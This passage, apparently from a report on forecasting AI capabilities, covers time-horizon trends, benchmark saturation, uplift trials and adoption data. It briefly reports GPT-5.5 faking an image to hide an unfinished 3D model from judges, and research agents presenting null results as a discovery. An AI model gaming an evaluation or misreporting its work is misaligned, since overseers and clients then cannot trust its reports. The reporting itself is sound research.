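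Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models reach 80% success on OpenAI's own research work only for tasks of about 16 minutes, one thirty-third of the length the benchmark trend would suggest. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If the 33-fold gap is constant, it equals about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by a year and a half. That is a modest delay on a five-year view. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, and if so, the benchmark trend can't be used to predict when models will manage real tasks of a given length.

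### One year, three years, five years

To extend the trend, we need only a starting value and a doubling time:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

If a time horizon of H0 doubles every D days, it will be H0 × 2^(t/D) after t days. METR's January 2026 analysis gives a doubling time of 89 days when fitted to only the most recent models, and 196.5 days when fitted to the whole series since 2019. Starting from 16 hours, the shorter doubling time gives 365/89 = 4.1 doublings in a year and a time horizon of 16 × 2^4.1, or about 275 hours. The longer one gives 1.86 doublings and a time horizon of about 58 hours.

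| Years ahead | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196.5 days | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 hours (seven working weeks) | 58 hours (a week and a half) | 4.7 |
| 3 | 81,000 hours (40 working years) | 760 hours (19 working weeks) | 106 |
| 5 | 24 million hours (12,000 working years) | 10,000 hours (five working years) | 2,400 |

After one year, the two answers differ by a factor of 4.7, but a person could still plan around a range of a week and a half to seven weeks. After five years, they differ by a factor of about 2,400. One is a job that would occupy a single programmer until 2031, and the other would occupy 2,400 programmers for the same period. Both doubling times come from the same data, so the data barely constrain the answer for 2031.

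The disagreement grows because the doubling time is in the exponent, so an error in it compounds. Even a 10% error, about the most that ErnestScribbler found, changes the forecast based on an 89-day doubling time by about 30% after one year and by a factor of 3.6 after five. If METR has the starting value wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is wrong by that same factor after both one year and five.

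The largest projected task lengths may be meaningless, because it's unclear whether a task of 24 million hours, in METR's sense, exists. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, and organisations complete work that takes thousands of person-years by dividing it up. Nobody has yet timed a person on a task of even a thousand hours.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR found that an exponential curve fits its early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, but growth that will later level off looks exponential at first, so this doesn't rule out a future slowdown.

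*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It argues that companies sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 by putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, starting from a small base. They can't keep multiplying that computing power so quickly once it takes up a large share of the budget, so the essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. It also allowed that AI might speed up research enough to shorten the doubling time instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that possibility, but most of its key evidence is redacted. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that the slowdown hadn't arrived by then, though it could still come in 2027.

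The trend is quite useful for forecasting a year or so ahead. If GPT-6 Astra can do 40-hour tasks, then 160-hour tasks, which are about a month of work, are two doublings away. A model would reach them in about April 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in about October 2027 if it is 196.5 days. Both dates fall in 2027, so which rate is right makes little difference to the forecast year.

The same method helps with the first section's question about software engineers, whether AI would complete 40-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2027. Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Forty hours is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. The faster trend reaches 40 hours in early 2027 and the slower one around the turn of 2028, at the deadline. An 85% chance looks reasonable on these figures, as long as somebody has built a test with enough 40-hour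 tasks to settle the question.

### Why steady progress looks sudden

Time horizons mostly cover software, so a broader measure is useful. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI has estimated that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

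Naam reports that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. A rise of 14 or 15 points a year would then mean about three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because companies train their models heavily on programming and mathematics. If both measures give those subjects a lot of weight, both could overstate progress in everything else. An ECI point is also only a unit in a statistical model, so 15 points in 2026 needn't be the same gain in ability as 15 points in 2024.

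The ECI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, d:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − d)/s))

The number s determines how sharply scores respond to ability. Suppose s is four points and ability rises by 15 points a year. A model 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7%. Eight months later, its successor is 10 points below and scores 8%. After another 16 months, the latest model is 10 points above and scores 92%. Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone watching only the scores would have seen little change for eight months and then what looked like a breakthrough.

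Tests then saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Lee's example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best score rose from 44% in 2020 to 86% with GPT-4 in 2023. It has hardly moved since, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that hasn't seen the answers can't score much above 93%. Someone who looked only at MMLU would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

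When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Those two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Errors in the problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures. But if Tier 4 had a similar error rate, more than half of its original problems were sound, and the 2025 models failed nearly all of those too. Most of the rise must be real, but the change in problems makes the two percentages unsuitable for calculating a growth rate.

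The tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve, have stayed the same, but scores can depend heavily on the software around the model. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which differed because of the harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory.

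The like-for-like series is therefore 0.5%, 30% and 62.7%. If we treat each score as a success rate, the odds of success (the share of successes divided by the share of failures) roughly tripled every month in both periods, even though the scores seem to leap suddenly. The odds rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 in the four months to July, then to 1.7 in the next six weeks. With only three points this could be a coincidence, but it's what the formula above would lead us to expect from steady progress.

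The 99.9% result is important for judging what AI can do in 2026, which depends on the best result anyone can get with any harness. It should be left out of estimates of how fast models are improving. If the odds triple every month, combining the two results would make a same-day difference between two harnesses look like about six months of progress.

### Computing power

Trends in computing power are easier to extend than trends in ability, because companies have to order chips and build data centres before they can use them. *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues that found the computing power behind leading models was growing three- to fourfold a year. Over five years, growth at those rates would multiply it by 243 to 1,024. The high projection is about four times the low one, compared with 2,400 times for the time horizon.

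*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) concludes that the computing power used to train the largest AI models could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. A company could then train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. This is a projection of what is feasible, and it assumes that companies can get enough electricity, chips and useful training data, and that delays in sending information between chips don't slow very large training runs too much. Companies would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which they will do only if they expect AI to earn it back.

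The last assumption makes the years after 2030 harder to predict than the years before. *METR Time Horizons* argues that increasing computing power at this pace would then cost trillions of dollars. If AI hasn't become extremely profitable by then, that growth has to slow, and progress would probably slow with it.

Even a perfect forecast of computing power wouldn't be enough to forecast ability. Before 2024 the two grew at about the same rate. In 2024 and 2025 the time horizon grew about tenfold a year, while spending on computing grew no faster than before. The extra progress came from using the computing power differently.

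OpenAI's perplexity figures show a similar pattern. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, here after its initial training but before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models went from minutes to hours. Anyone tracking only the initial training would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress. Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3, which is a reason to doubt that progress now depends on reinforcement learning alone.

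## Controlled trials and tests on real work

The trends above show what models can do by themselves, but not how much they help the people using them. For example, an AI might be able to fix a bug, but explaining the bug to it might take a programmer longer than fixing it herself. Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with AI than without it. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the AI with people who don't.

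The comparison is fair only if chance decides who gets the AI. People who choose to use AI may be more enthusiastic, or may have work that suits it better, so comparing users with non-users mixes these differences with the effect of the AI. A randomised controlled trial assigns each person or task to one of two groups by chance, as if by a coin flip. With enough people or tasks, the groups are alike on average, even in ways the researchers never thought of. Any remaining difference in their results comes from the AI or from luck, and the confidence interval indicates how much could be luck.

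Trials are slow, however, so the models they test are old by the time the results appear. The biology trial described below began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. At the doubling times in the last section, the best models' time horizon would have grown two- to fivefold in those eight months. It is therefore more accurate to date a trial by the models it tested than by when it was published.

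### Developers who were slower but felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of AI coding tools. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had each worked on a large public software project, for about five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each job. The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models between February and June 2025.

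The developers had to list the jobs before the coin flip because AI can change what gets counted. It may write longer code that does the same thing, and developers may split one job into several. A study that counted lines of code or finished jobs could then show a gain even if nobody had achieved more.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

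An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 engineers do a complex task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Google's tools dated from the summer of 2024 and were older than METR's, so better models can't explain why its engineers did better. The difference must come from the people, tools, tasks or chance. METR's programmers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI probably had less to add.

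One developer in METR's study wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the result would go out of date so quickly that citing it three months later would be a mistake. The developer had also held back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

This problem largely undermined the follow-up trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 and which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants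 said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true average saving is 24%. If she keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%, even if the researchers randomize the remaining tasks correctly.

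Developers had also started running several AI agents at once. They would begin another job while an agent worked on the first, and then couldn't say how long either had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

METR is therefore changing the design. It may run shorter trials with higher pay, or set the tasks itself so that developers can't withhold any. It could also give each developer AI for all their work or none of it, but then even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join. Using firms' records of developers' output would avoid the refusals, but developers at firms usually choose when to use AI.

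Surveys cost less than trials but are less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Asked about the value of their work, the median respondent claimed to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that don't matter much, such as building an elaborate data display they didn't need.

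Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

AI was probably speeding up experienced developers by early 2026, so the slowdown found in 2025 is out of date, but nobody has a good measurement of the size of the gain. The first trial also found that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time, which is still a good reason to doubt the surveys.

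### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests, including questions about how to fix failed experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models also help beginners do physical experiments. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

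The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Medical researchers use the skills these tasks require, but someone planning an attack could use them too. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

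Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

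Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a tenfold average gain, but it leaves a doubling quite possible, and AI could even have reduced successes by a quarter. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

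AI seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

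A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, while the written tests use questions that experts have already phrased well. The trial also measured only what these beginners got out of the models, and two in five of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. People who have used AI for years, with better models, might do better.

Experts expected too much here too. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, compared with 12% of the others. But recent forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low. Both can be true if models are improving faster than people expect but help a given user less than their test scores suggest.

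### Debating champions against chatbots

AI did much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

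| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They lost even after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

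The AI won largely because it could write more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI similar limits on length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at spotting false ones.

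In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating.

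The participants were also paid to read what the AI wrote, and few voters will spend 14 minutes chatting with a campaign's software. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can beat experts in a typed conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could decide an election. The fading may matter less in fundraising, because a fundraiser needs to hold someone's attention only until they donate.

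### Two tests of office work

The next two tests compare AI's finished work with a professional's rather than measuring uplift, so they come closer to showing whether AI could replace the professional on that job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test, uses tasks that professionals wrote based on their own work. In February 2026 the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval.

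| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | 3D models, animations, floor plans, music | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, emails |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and it is at least as good as the professional's | Experts who don't know which work is AI's prefer it or call it a tie |
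| Best score in October 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

Someone who saw only the GDPval score might think AI was ready to take over most office work, while someone who saw only the Remote Labor Index score might think it was almost useless. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute much of the gap between the scores to the kind of work tested. Models are better with text than with images, sound and 3D shapes, and the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects that judges can assess by looking or listening. In the index's early runs, models also had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software.

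The projects' greater length seems a less likely explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, success on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. The models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish some long jobs in minutes. This is also a reason not to apply METR's time horizon outside software, since that measure depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer.

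The way the work is judged may also affect the results. A client can reject a whole animation because of one ugly scene, while an expert comparing two reports may prefer the one with the better layout. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in GDPval's original results and was especially good at layout, although GPT-5 was more accurate.

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8%. Some of the increase came from a better setup, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with much the same setup, so most of the gap between those two models probably reflects a difference in ability, though Fable 5 costs more to run and had three times the budget.

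The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished, but a judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help compare them but not measure how many jobs they can do.

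An AI system with a perfect score on both tests would still be far from able to automate these professions, because the tests give complete instructions and no client changes her mind halfway through. Brand and Burnham expect people in such jobs to do less of the work by hand and spend more time delegating and checking it. That could still be a large change, and a firm might need fewer people.

A later test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives a result between the two. The best model passed 45.9% of the 122 professional tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Results depend so much on which work a test includes that no single percentage can describe AI's ability to do office work.

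### Improving a program and answering an open question

Research work shows a similar contrast. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget up to which AI achieves more improvement on a problem than people would for the same money. With larger budgets, people achieve more because the AI runs out of good ideas.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% reduction took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 achieved nothing that held up when METR checked it, while Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5%.

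That is a small contribution next to an estimated $250,000 of human effort. But the agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, and METR didn't test the models that came out in the summer of 2026. It also tested only AI working alone. Researchers who use AI for the parts it does well might do better than either people or AI alone, though METR's first developer trial suggests they might not.

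The contest has a clear measure of success, which a lot of research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

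The agents did all the engineering without help, including setting up and running the experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing and presented that as a discovery. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

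Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments. A person with the same technical skill would be a useful research assistant but couldn't yet run a project.

The study covered only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But ordinary peer review is inconsistent too. When a major AI conference had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and got similar failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model. The evidence is about models from mid-2026, which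 have already been replaced.

### Using a trial to think about 2028 and 2031

Positive results tend to stay valid longer than negative ones. Once AI has beaten debating champions in a fair trial, that ability is unlikely to disappear by 2028, although companies may restrict it. A failure caused by a weak model can be out of date within months. The slowdown METR found lasted less than a year, and the biology result may not last much longer. A sensible forecaster looking a year or two ahead therefore treats successes as a minimum and asks why each failure happened.

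In cybersecurity, an ability seen in tests can lead to a real incident within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute published test results in April and May 2026 that showed models rapidly getting better at hacking without human help. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The usual delays between capability and effect didn't apply because no company had to adopt anything first.

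Repeated tests can support a rough one-year forecast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, a roughly sevenfold rise in the odds of success. Another rise like that would take it to about 58%. If half of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from one-time gains from better software and longer time limits, the same method gives about 34%. Either would be a big change for freelance designers, but the calculation rests on one short period of growth, so extending it to 2031 would be unwise.

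Trials are also a limited guide to effects five years out because they change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Better models won't remove this limit. A developer in a trial gets AI, but her colleagues, her manager and the rules for checking code stay the same. By 2031, firms may have reorganised around AI, which could make the benefit much larger. AI's effect on persuasion could be smaller than in trials, since rival campaigns will have AI too and people may learn to ignore its messages.

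## What AI already in use has changed in adoption, output and jobs

In a trial, researchers give people AI and measure the result. Outside trials, a firm has to decide to buy it, its staff have to choose to use it, and their colleagues have to deal with the extra work it produces. Researchers can track these steps through surveys, software logs and payroll records, which cover millions of people doing their real jobs. But the first people to get AI weren't chosen at random, so it is much harder to tell what AI caused than in a trial.

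### Who uses AI, and for how much of the day

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. Until November 2025, it asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

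About 9% of firms reported using AI in mid-2025 on the old survey question, and about 18% did at the end of the year on the new one, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Joining the two series would misleadingly suggest that adoption doubled in six months, so Poleg's *Firms using AI* marks the change of question as a break in the chart. Adoption was still growing quickly on the old question alone, rising 68% in the year to September 2025. On the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives figures between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. A rise from 17% to 20% in that time would be nearly as fast at an annual rate, though sampling error could account for part of it.

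Asking firms about their plans seems to be an inexpensive way to forecast AI adoption half a year ahead, though it can't help much with forecasts for 2031. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 22% expected to use it by about the middle of 2026.

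Estimates of adoption also depend heavily on whom researchers ask. The Census Bureau's figures give a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, more than a third of whom worked at firms with over $1 billion in annual revenue.

| What researchers counted | When | Share using AI |
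|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted equally | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| People in the US using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Respondents to McKinsey's survey whose organisation uses AI regularly | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Working hours in which Americans used generative AI | August 2025 | 5.7% |

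The last figure comes from the same survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming as the 41%, and was up from 4.1% nine months earlier. On average, people who used AI at work used it in about one of every seven working hours. The number of weekly ChatGPT users is a much weaker guide to economic change, because it includes people who use it only for personal tasks such as finding a recipe.

### What AI could help with and what people use it for

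In March 2026 Anthropic published a comparison that people often misleadingly summarize as "AI could do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics but does only 33%". Both figures are real, but the summary is imprecise about what each one measures.

The 94% comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. They gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could let someone do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also require extra software, and 0 otherwise. The 94% is the average score, weighted by the time each task takes, so it doesn't measure how much of the work could be done without a person.

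Anthropic calculated the 33% from use of its own model, Claude, so the figure leaves out ChatGPT and every other company's models. A task counted if Claude could in theory speed it up and people used Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude handled by itself got full weight, and tasks that people did together with Claude got half. If programmers used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, their score would be only about 50%, so much of the gap would remain even with constant use.

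Some of the gap reflects slow adoption. Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising prescription refills the top score, but Anthropic never saw anyone use Claude for this. Claude can probably do it, but the law, the pharmacy's software or the need for someone to check the result may get in the way. Another 30% of workers, such as cooks and lifeguards, have jobs in which Anthropic found almost no use of Claude.

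The ratings are at least a decent guide to where people will use AI, though not to when, since Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed as feasible. The ratings also describe the models of early 2023, before AI agents could work through a long job alone, so the range of feasible tasks is probably larger now.

### Much more code, slightly more software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months. Output would be measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check and add to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 802 of the company's developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests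 a month to 44.3.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then removed the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter's output rose 50% while the others' rose 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be about 36% (1.5 divided by 1.1). This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both groups' output would have changed at the same rate without AI. It can fail if the keenest people adopt AI just as they start working harder.

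The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these are too low because the methods attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. They may be right, but estimates from the same logs evidently vary widely with the method used.

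The programmers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled only after about nine months of use, so a six-week trial would have missed most of the gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but code that is merely hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

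This company was close to ideal for AI. It didn't limit what developers spent on the tools, and by April 2026 they were using $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, per person per month. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older ones, so a bank with decades-old software would probably gain less than this company did.

#### From lines of code to programs people use

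A pull request is many steps away from a program that somebody wants. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each new AI user with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

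| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The 17-fold rise in lines is partly an illusion, because AI tends to write wordy code. The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, and having more of one makes up only poorly for lacking the other. With the numbers that best fit the autocomplete data, and with human effort unchanged, a simple form of the model is

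y = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the multiple by which the previous stage's output has grown, and y is the resulting multiple for the next stage's output. If x is 2, y is about 1.43, so doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's by about 43%. Even if x is infinite, y is only 1.59. There are five steps from lines of code to releases, and after all five, unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9%.

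Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%, so it had already reached the limit. Agents did better because they also take over some later steps, such as preparing the pull request. If the model is roughly right, faster code-writing will add little between now and 2031, and the gains will depend on whether AI can take over reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. However, Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and human effort need not stay fixed, since a firm can move programmers from writing code to reviewing it.

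People may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Adopting agents that work alongside the programmer was followed by a 109% rise, so busy periods could explain only a small part of it.

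Software also has to be used to have an effect. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share that received fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be bad, or they may be fine but hard to find. People also have limited time to spend on their phones.

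App stores don't include the software that firms write for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. That saves the firm money, but the company that would have sold the software loses a customer.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an analysis of work by 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised code output by only 3.6%. Demirer's figures are larger, but they are compatible with this one if it is an average over all developers, including those who barely use AI.

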